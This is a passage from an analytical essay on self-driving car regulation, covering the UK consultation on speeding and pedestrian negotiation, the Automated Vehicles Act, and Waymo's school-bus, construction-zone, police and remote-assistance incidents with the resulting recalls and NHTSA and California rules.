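On speeding, the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety argued that "accepted tolerances" don't give anybody permission to speed. Police guidelines suggest enforcement only above the limit plus 10% plus 2 mph, partly because measuring equipment isn't perfectly accurate. In a 30 mph zone, that threshold is 35 mph, and a car has about 36% more kinetic energy at that speed than at 30. Transport Systems Catapult predicted that any tolerance would become the new limit, because manufacturers would compete to make their cars attractive.

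On the other side, the infrastructure company Amey described a car that is overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when it detects a broken-down lorry ahead in its own lane. Speeding up briefly might get it past the moving lorry in time. The safety council answered that designers should keep the car out of such situations. That is sound advice for avoidable cases, but it doesn't help a car that is already in that situation and can't brake in time.

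The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 of its members and found much more support for speeding. 85% would allow it for safety, 75% to avoid braking sharply when the limit drops, and 68% to help traffic flow. But the respondents were motorists, and the people most at risk from a faster car are often pedestrians.

The question about pedestrians drew the angriest replies, partly because of its wording. The Commissions asked about a car edging forward so that a pedestrian who doesn't move "faces some chance of being injured". One respondent called this a "crazy question", and many worried about people who are blind, deaf or unable to move quickly. But DeafblindUK said that edging could be acceptable if the car always stopped before touching anyone. More respondents might have agreed if the Commissions had asked about edging with that condition.

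Charles Fox, who studies how automated vehicles and pedestrians negotiate for space, gave the boldest argument in favour. Like Brooks, he expected pedestrians to exploit a car that always stops, and he concluded that the car needs a small but real chance of carrying out a threat. He accepted that the threat need not be a collision. One consultancy suggested increasingly loud warnings or, to provoke debate, spraying water ahead of the car. If being sprayed is more unpleasant than waiting, the threat would work without injuring anyone, though pedestrians who got wet, such as a parent with a pushchair, could fairly complain.

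The Freight Transport Association proposed that cars should edge towards people who are moving but not towards people who are standing still. This rule might work in a crowd leaving a football match, but a person walking slowly may be unable to walk any faster, so the car would still need to recognise who can get out of its way.

### From the consultation to the law

The Commissions accepted part of Kaplan's argument. They concluded that a digital highway code with precise rules for every instance was impossible, and that expecting developers to prescribe a car's behaviour for every scenario was just as unrealistic. But they saw a trend towards replacing broad standards with numbers, such as a minimum distance for passing cyclists. They suggested a forum like Singapore's, where developers and regulators could agree on how to apply road rules, including when a car may cross a white line. Guided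 by broad principles, the forum would keep adding to the incomplete rules.

Respondents to a later consultation suggested that automated cars should be from 5% to 75% safer overall than human drivers. Nobody argued that the economic benefits would justify more injuries. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a summary of their final report, calls the choice of safety standard "essentially a political question" and leaves it to ministers.

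Under the Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, a car passes the self-driving test only if it can travel autonomously, "safely and legally" (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The Act counts a car as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Ministers must also write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The law firm Stewarts points out that this is a higher standard than that of the average driver, who may be tired or distracted (Clinch and Chamberlayne, *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*).

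The government published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), officials will now analyse the responses. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects ministers to put the final version before Parliament in 2027.

### Can rules meet the standard?

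National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists the draft's ten principles. They describe how a car should drive, not how its software should work, so a scripted car and one with a learned policy could both qualify. The government also decided against a separate principle on explainability, as Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* notes, so the draft doesn't explicitly favour scripts for being easier to explain.

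Several principles suit scripted rules, such as the principle that cars should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to using the road. The Code already contains the exception that defenders of scripts would write for Kaplan's delivery truck. Drivers may cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear.

Cars should also operate only within their design limits and have a strategy for when they might exceed them. The Commissions took a similar view in 2022, when they said a self-driving car needn't cope with a plane landing on the motorway. For more common problems that its software can't handle, such as floods, it should recognise that it has left its operational design domain and either hand over to a person or stop safely.

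Other principles are harder to turn into a list. Cars should take "contextually appropriate" action when they detect a hazard, behave in ways that other road users understand, and be considerate around people at greater risk, such as children and disabled people. Engineers can script some of this, such as by giving a wheelchair user more time to cross. But a careful human driver would also slow down for a loose horse, even if no instructor had mentioned one. Stewarts objected that "considerate" sounds weaker than the careful-and-competent standard and asked for stronger wording, though that might still not tell engineers what to measure.

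A scripted car could plausibly meet the standard on a motorway, where there are few kinds of road user and almost no negotiation with pedestrians. In a city centre, the standard comes closer to requiring general competence, especially in recognising what is happening. The car's responses could still be quite simple, since it is usually right to slow down for a confused pedestrian, a child chasing a ball or a loose horse, provided the car detects them in time.

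### What specialists say they need

The experts in Dong and colleagues' 2025 study also put recognition and prediction first. The researchers reviewed 68 papers and interviewed ten specialists, who complained that current automated cars were too cautious and couldn't interpret signals such as a waving hand. They then drew up a design for a "socially compliant" car and surveyed opinion of it online, recruiting respondents through academic mailing lists and at conferences. They received 99 responses and discarded nine that were contradictory or came from people who lacked confidence in their answers.

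The remaining 90 respondents came from 29 countries, but only one was from the United States. More than half were researchers. They expected socially compliant cars to bring fairly modest improvements, with average ratings of 1.04 for safety and 0.54 for efficiency on a scale from −3 to 3. Of the 90, 72 said they would like to buy such a car.

Respondents rated how much the car needed each of nine abilities on a scale of 1 to 7. Anticipating what other road users will do scored highest, at 6.29. Balancing several goals, such as safety and energy use, came next at 5.76, and managing trade-offs between the car's interests and other people's scored 5.61. All nine averaged above 4.8, which is unsurprising because the respondents were interested in the subject and the abilities all sound useful.

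The researchers asked specialists which of six abilities engineers could express mathematically. Balancing goals ranked first, and adapting to local culture and social norms ranked last. This gives some support to Kaplan's side, because the specialists judged the part of driving that depends most on social norms to be the hardest to write down. However, their answers are forecasts and don't show that anyone has tried to write it down and failed.

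The survey can't settle whether a car with good rules and a fallback would be enough, because it had no question about this and its title and questions presupposed that social compliance was worth developing. The respondents, who were recruited to discuss socially skilled cars, still wanted fixed limits and suggested starting on highways and other simple roads before moving into cities. The proposed design also includes a separate module of safety constraints that checks the car's socially adapted decisions.

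### What people say, do and ought to do

People's answers to a hypothetical dilemma may not predict what they would do in a real one. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) told participants that a machine was about to give five mice a painful electric shock, unless they pressed a button to direct it to a single mouse in another cage. In this group, 84% pressed the button, though no mouse was actually shocked. Among people who only read about the choice, 66% said they would press it. The experiment didn't involve pedestrians or car purchases, but the gap is a reason to distrust precise percentages from surveys about hypothetical crashes.

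One respondent to the British consultation said that society has chosen not to enforce its own speed limits. Designers could therefore claim to be doing what people want whether their car copies human drivers or keeps to the limit. Asking drivers which car they prefer would show whether they recognise the conflict, but not which car is safer for a child crossing the road.

A large majority does not make a policy right. Moral Machine visitors favoured people of high social status, and few governments would write that into law. Results also depend on whom researchers ask. In a poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 people, or 80% of those who replied, said that automated cars should never mount the pavement. That group is far smaller than the RAC's 2,201 motorists, who were answering a different question, but it probably includes more people who could not move out of a car's way quickly.

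## Driverless machines in public: street studies, crash records and incidents

Nissan's research centre in Silicon Valley employed ethnographers, who study people by watching them in everyday life, to help design self-driving cars that would fit in with other traffic. In *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), two of them, Erik Vinkhuyzen and Melissa Cefkin, described how hard it was to turn what road users do from moment to moment into algorithms.

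If an ethnographer reports that a driver at a four-way stop creeps forward to claim her turn, an engineer still has to decide how far and how fast the car should creep, and what it should do if the other car creeps too. The ethnographer may have no answer, because the driver wasn't following a number. The specialists in Dong and colleagues' study only predicted that social norms would be hard to express mathematically, whereas Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin had tried it and found it hard. Their difficulty doesn't prove that nobody can do it, and a rough rule for creeping forward may still be good enough.

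### Yielding, going and getting in the way

Vinkhuyzen later worked with Barry Brown and Mathias Broth on *The Halting Problem* (2023), which analyses videos uploaded by members of the public showing Waymo's cars and Teslas running Full Self-Driving software. It focuses on yielding, where one road user slows down so that another can go. Some of the cars failed to yield to other people, and some failed to go when another driver had yielded to them.

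If a driverless car slows down because its software can't identify an object, the driver opposite may think it is giving way and pull out. Human drivers who want to go first often keep their speed or edge into the gap, which is pushy but easy to understand. An engineer could script a firmer start, such as moving off within a second of the other car stopping, but the software would still have to work out whether the other driver had stopped for the driverless car or for something else, such as a cyclist.

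As with Brown's earlier collection, the study can't show how often these mistakes happen.

Delivery robots have an easier job because they travel at walking pace. Hannah Pelikan, Stuart Reeves and Marina Cantarutti filmed some for *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (2024). Most people hardly reacted to them, but the researchers conclude that people in effect let the robots through by making small adjustments. The robots' smooth progress therefore depends partly on the people around them, which is a mild version of Kaplan's complaint about the robot that everybody has to avoid.

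Stepping aside takes most people a second, but not everyone can do it. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a road when a delivery robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed, leaving her in the roadway as the lights changed. The robot hit nobody, and a cautious designer would program it to stop when in doubt. A rule against waiting on kerb ramps would be easy to write, but the designer would first have to think of wheelchair users.

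### Crash rates and who counts them

Waymo's driverless taxis make more than half a million trips a week, according to a company statement in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). That is enough driving to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Streetsblog reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. Waymo claims 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*.

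These figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. A police-reportable crash can involve little more than a dented bumper, and even a carefully driven car can do little to avoid being hit from behind at a red light. Serious injuries depend more on speed and late braking, which software can control. The institute's figure is a more trustworthy comparison because Waymo didn't do the counting.

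An earlier study by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It compared the taxis' crashes with crash records of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the kinds of street that the taxis use. In that comparison, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt.

That baseline includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car can beat it comfortably and still fall short of the British standard of a careful and competent driver. This is one reason Waymo built its Reference Driver.

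Raw crash totals are less useful. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). NHTSA collects these reports to find defects, and calculating a crash rate from them would require the miles driven.

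The comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's mixture of rules, trained networks and remote staff avoids crashes better than human drivers do on the streets where it operates. But crash statistics won't include a patient who dies because a driverless car stopped across an ambulance's path and the paramedics arrived ten minutes late, or a pedestrian who stays on the kerb because she can't tell what the car is about to do. A car can even improve its crash rate by standing still while other people deal with the obstruction.

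Crash statistics also can't show whether a lawful speed was a considerate one. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl outside a school in Santa Monica. HeadTopics reports that she had climbed out of a car stopped in a line of traffic, the taxi was doing about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, and her injuries were minor. NHTSA is investigating whether the taxi was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. Himmelreich's question about the crosswalk with a poor view applies here too, since somebody has to choose how far below the limit a car should drive when children are nearby.

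### The letter of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases", the engineers' term for situations at the margin of what a design must handle.

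If NHTSA is right, the pattern is poor evidence for Kaplan's claim that situations are too varied to list, because any driving instructor could list ambulances, flares and cones. In several of the best-documented incidents, the car had a script and something else went wrong. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) is therefore wrong about those incidents when it agrees with Kaplan and attributes the trouble to unexpected situations that the cars "have no script to handle".

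The letter doesn't give the number of incidents, or say how many emergency scenes the cars passed without trouble. It also describes no individual case, so it can't explain why a driverless car blocked an ambulance in Austin in March 2026. A car might do that for at least four reasons:

- **Missing rule:** nobody had told it how to make way in a narrow street.
- **Misfiring rule:** an instruction meant for another purpose, such as a ban on mounting the kerb, kept it where it was.
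- **Failed perception:** its software didn't detect the ambulance or understand the siren.
- **Failed fallback:** its software was unsure, stopped the car, and waited for a remote helper while the ambulance waited too.

Each fault needs a different repair, but a bystander's video would look much the same in all four cases.

### School buses and a misplaced courtesy

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is folded away. Waymo's cars had this rule, and also a courtesy rule against holding up priority vehicles such as buses.

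According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to let it through while the bus's lights were still flashing.

The cars applied a courtesy rule in the wrong situation. A person would not think it polite to drive past a school bus while children are getting off, so the incident gives some support to the view that robots need social understanding. But engineers could fix the fault by ranking one rule above the other, and Waymo's update stopped the cars from putting the courtesy ahead of staying still.

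The old courtesy rule had caused no such trouble before the release. Censi and colleagues proved that adding a rule high in a ranking can reverse old decisions. Here, a change to the prediction stage had the same effect though the rules stayed the same. Engineers who check only the rules after an update would miss this kind of fault.

Waymo finished updating 3,067 cars on 17 November 2025. Austin's school district asked the company to go further and stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied. Waymo replied publicly that the software fixes were enough and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

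The fixes did not stop the violations. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The Austin district had recorded 19 violations, including one in which a pupil was crossing the street. Waymo says it has greatly improved the cars and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches the violation.

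Investigators haven't established whether the later incidents had the same cause, and some probably didn't. According to NHTSA's request for information to Waymo, the car in the case that prompted the first investigation came out of a side street on the right of the bus and passed in front of it. Stop arms are on the driver's side, so the bus may have hidden them from the car's sensors.

### When the human helper is wrong

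*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up pupils. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. A staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it.

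The car had the relevant rule and applied it correctly, stopping even though its software wasn't certain what it had detected. The fallback was to ask a human helper, whose wrong answer to a simple question led the car to commit a violation. The helper had an adult's general competence, but this evidently did not prevent the mistake.

The board hasn't said why the helper answered as they did. The picture may have been poor, or the helper may have been in a hurry. Whatever the reason, a cautious script could have reduced the risk, for example by keeping the car still until a second person agreed or the bus moved off. This would sometimes hold up traffic for a minute behind an ordinary parked bus.

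Traffic law is a better guide to stopping for school buses than local drivers' behaviour. In this incident, people were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus. A policy trained on that scene would have learned to pass, and a fleet compared with those drivers would have looked no worse than average.

### An officer hidden from view

On 8 May 2026 a police officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled to a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives these details from the company's recall filing. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car had followed the officer's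 directions before something obstructed its view.

The software recognised the officer and obeyed the signal, but it seems to have lacked a rule that an order still applies when the person who gave it is out of sight. Driving manuals do not need to include this rule because every human learner already knows it. It is a good example of the courtesies Kaplan describes as so familiar that people hardly notice them.

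Engineers can still write the missing rule. If the car must wait until the officer signals again, the rule also needs a time limit or some way to detect that the officer has left. Otherwise the car may wait forever. Waymo finished its update on 6 November.

### Closed lanes, before and after the fix

Waymo has had trouble with freeway construction zones, and its record there can be compared before and after a remedy, which is rarely possible. The first three rows of this table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the last two come from AutoSpies' account of the November filing.

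| Date in 2026 | Place | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| 1 October to 6 November | not given | 8 |
| 9 November | not given | 3 |

In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs closing a ramp without recognising them, which is a failure of perception. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These faults need different fixes. The software needs a new ranking of hazards if it recognised the cones but treated a nearby lorry as more dangerous, but a new ranking won't help if it failed to recognise what the cones meant, which requires better recognition.

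The June update addressed both. It also made the cars slow down if they detected a possible construction zone, a sensible default because it doesn't require a confident detection.

There were 13 incidents in 38 days before the update and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. The comparison is crude because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, its fleet had grown from 3,871 cars to 4,488 by November, and the two filings may define an incident differently. Even so, the update clearly didn't solve the problem, since incidents continued after it.

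Eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, at half a million trips a week, come to about one in 330,000 trips. If every trip carried the same risk, someone who took two rides a day would expect to wait about 450 years for an incident, but the fleet as a whole had one about every five days. This is why passengers can honestly say the cars are excellent while highway workers have good reason to fear them.

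Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, so they do not affect its crash rate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles still judged them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it operates.

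### The police traffic break

The second incident behind the ban happened on 6 November on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back traffic so that people can work safely on the road ahead. A driverless Waymo car tried to get past, and officers steered their cars into its path until it stayed back, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

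Two articles give different accounts of the same video. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes a car that tried to speed past the police blockade in the left lane, with workers and a construction vehicle ahead. According to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, officers were clearing debris, and the Waymo car edged towards an opening and hesitated.

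A car that sped past may not have registered the patrol cars as police, whereas one that edged and hesitated may have detected them and treated them as slow vehicles to overtake. In that case it was willing to go round an obstruction, as Kaplan wanted his car to be behind the delivery truck, but failed at the harder task of judging when doing so was safe.

The rule "Never overtake a moving police car with its lights flashing" would cover most traffic breaks, which are routine in California and therefore foreseeable. The rule needs an exception for when the driver of the patrol car waves traffic past, and the software must recognise the wave.

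It is unknown whether the software had such a rule, identified the police cars, or asked remote staff for help. Police1 reports that it was also unclear whether anybody was inside the Waymo vehicle, and that the Highway Patrol had not communicated with Waymo. A group of officers improvised a fallback with their own vehicles, which worked.

### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a fire cut power to part of San Francisco, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo taxis stopped at the lights and in the middle of intersections. HeadTopics reports that they held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and that Waymo shut down its service.

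The cars did have a rule for dark traffic lights. Waymo said afterwards that they treat each one as a four-way stop and that they crossed more than 7,000 during the outage. But some cars also sent requests for remote staff to confirm that they could go, and the company said this fallback failed because so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up.

A backlog of help requests can grow quickly. Suppose ten helpers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. If 60 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After 15 minutes it contains 600 requests, and a new one waits half an hour. Each car in the queue may be blocking an intersection, which creates more confusion and more requests.

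Hiring enough helpers for a city-wide power cut would mean paying most of them to do nothing on ordinary days. Waymo chose instead to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively. This makes the existing rule more useful because the software can apply it with less uncertainty.

### What remote helpers do

Nobody outside the companies knows how much the cars depend on people. Edward Markey, an American senator, questioned seven companies about their remote assistance in February 2026. Markey (2026) told NHTSA that the companies refused to say how often helpers intervene, and that their standards varied widely, including those for helpers' qualifications and acceptable connection delay.

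That missing number matters to the whole disagreement. If a car needs help once every 10,000 miles, scripts and trained networks are handling nearly everything, but if it needs help every ten miles, people in an office are supplying much of its social competence. The refusal doesn't show which is closer to the truth, since a company might have commercial reasons to keep even a favourable figure secret.

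Remote assistance is the only remedy in use that openly relies on general competence, which human staff supply. Waymo gave these staff wider powers after the construction-zone incidents so that they could do more for a car that had already entered a closed area. Those powers also make a mistake like the one in Austin more serious. Streetsblog argues that regulators should know which actions staff can authorise, how the company records them, and how quickly it can withdraw that authority.

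### Recalls and smaller domains

Companies usually carry out a recall of driverless cars by sending new software to the fleet. The documented fixes to how the cars handle school buses and construction zones changed priorities, improved recognition and added cautious defaults. These are mostly improvements to rules and perception, and they don't try to give the car a general understanding of other people.

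Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, criticised this method in his *SAE ATS Keynote*, saying it was neither fair nor good policy to "play whack-a-mole" with enforcement while staying silent about expectations. His criticism resembles Kaplan's complaint about endless exceptions. The record so far fits a narrower version of that complaint, since the same two situations recurred after their fixes and regulators had to act on them again.

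Companies can also keep their cars out of situations they handle badly. After one of its cars entered a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026, although the software had detected that the water might be too deep, Waymo removed roads with a high risk of flooding from its service area. The pause on freeways works the same way. A smaller operational design domain is the most reliable of these remedies because it doesn't depend on the software recognising anything. But it makes the taxi less useful, and it can't keep the cars from meeting ambulances or school buses, which go wherever people live.

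Waymo had no finished repair when it filed the papers for its November recall over closed lanes. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Until the company has a remedy, it is keeping the cars off freeways to prevent the problem that the software can't.

### California's rules

Freedom Bunker reports that on 28 April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that let it restrict part of a company's driverless service and let police cite the company for its cars' traffic violations. The November order used the first power to bar the company's cars from freeways, where the incidents had happened, while leaving city streets open. The power to cite companies closes a gap in enforcement, since these cars have no driver to ticket.

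California's 2026 requirements also make companies answer calls from emergency services and keep cars out of areas that officials have closed. An exclusion zone is a clear example of a scripted rule. The car doesn't have to interpret smoke, flares or a shouted instruction, because an official has already decided that it shouldn't be there.

This should help with a large fire that lasts all afternoon. It can't help much in the first minutes, before anyone has drawn the zone, which may be when an ambulance most needs a clear road. Cars already inside the zone still have to get out, perhaps past fire engines and hoses. A traffic break moves along the freeway and may be over before an official could enter its position.

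A telephone line has a similar limit, because an officer who has to stop a car in the next five seconds has no time to call. The officer will step in front of the car or, as on Interstate 280, block it with a cruiser.

### What followed the July letter

NHTSA said it would schedule meetings with developers by the end of July. When it announced its policy package on 30 July, Morrison said in a speech that the first meetings were starting that morning, that several developers had sent plans, and that one had issued a recall. NHTSA also began work on new guidance on emergency services and remote assistance, to replace voluntary guidance from 2017.

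Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill in Congress that would require a round-the-clock hotline with a response within 30 seconds. It would also let officials order cars to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, points out that the July letter set no standard and bound nobody, whereas the bill has deadlines and civil penalties. The bill would mostly turn arrangements like California's into national rules, but it also tells NHTSA to set minimum standards for how cars must support emergency workers, which could require more judgement from the software.

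The traffic break in November shows that the problem remained after four months of meetings and plans. NHTSA hasn't published a count of such incidents from before or after the letter, so it's unclear whether the problem had been reduced.

### Can a federal test measure competence?

NHTSA began a rulemaking on 10 March 2026 that should lead to the first federal performance standards for automated driving. American law requires such standards to be objective and practicable. Morrison adds that the tests must be repeatable, and he contrasts this with the more subjective standards in Europe. These requirements weaken the support that his talk of "behavioral competencies" seems to give Kaplan's side.

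These conditions favour standards that test scripted behaviour. An official can place twelve cones across a lane, drive the car towards them at 60 mph and record whether it enters the lane. A standard requiring the car to "behave considerately near a construction site" would be much harder to defend in court. The standards will probably consist of situations with measurable results, and developers will know the situations in advance.

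Streetsblog suggests testing the exceptions as well. Manufacturers would identify conditions in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions, then demonstrate what the car does in each and what happens when the software's confidence drops. This wouldn't require general competence either, but the car would have to detect situations it can't handle. The case of the officer hidden by traffic shows how difficult that is, because the software apparently registered no uncertainty.

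A test can be objective without being identical each time. NHTSA could publish the pass mark and the range of conditions, then randomly choose the cone positions, weather and officer's gestures within that range. Developers could still check their cars beforehand, but couldn't tune them to one layout. The test would measure a limited kind of generality, the ability to cope with new versions of a listed situation. The cars lacked this ability when they recognised one closed lane and drove into the next.

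NHTSA and the engineering body SAE plan to produce competency standards within a year and finish their joint work within three years. California has set no end date for its ban on Waymo driving on freeways, and will lift it when the company has demonstrated that its corrections work.
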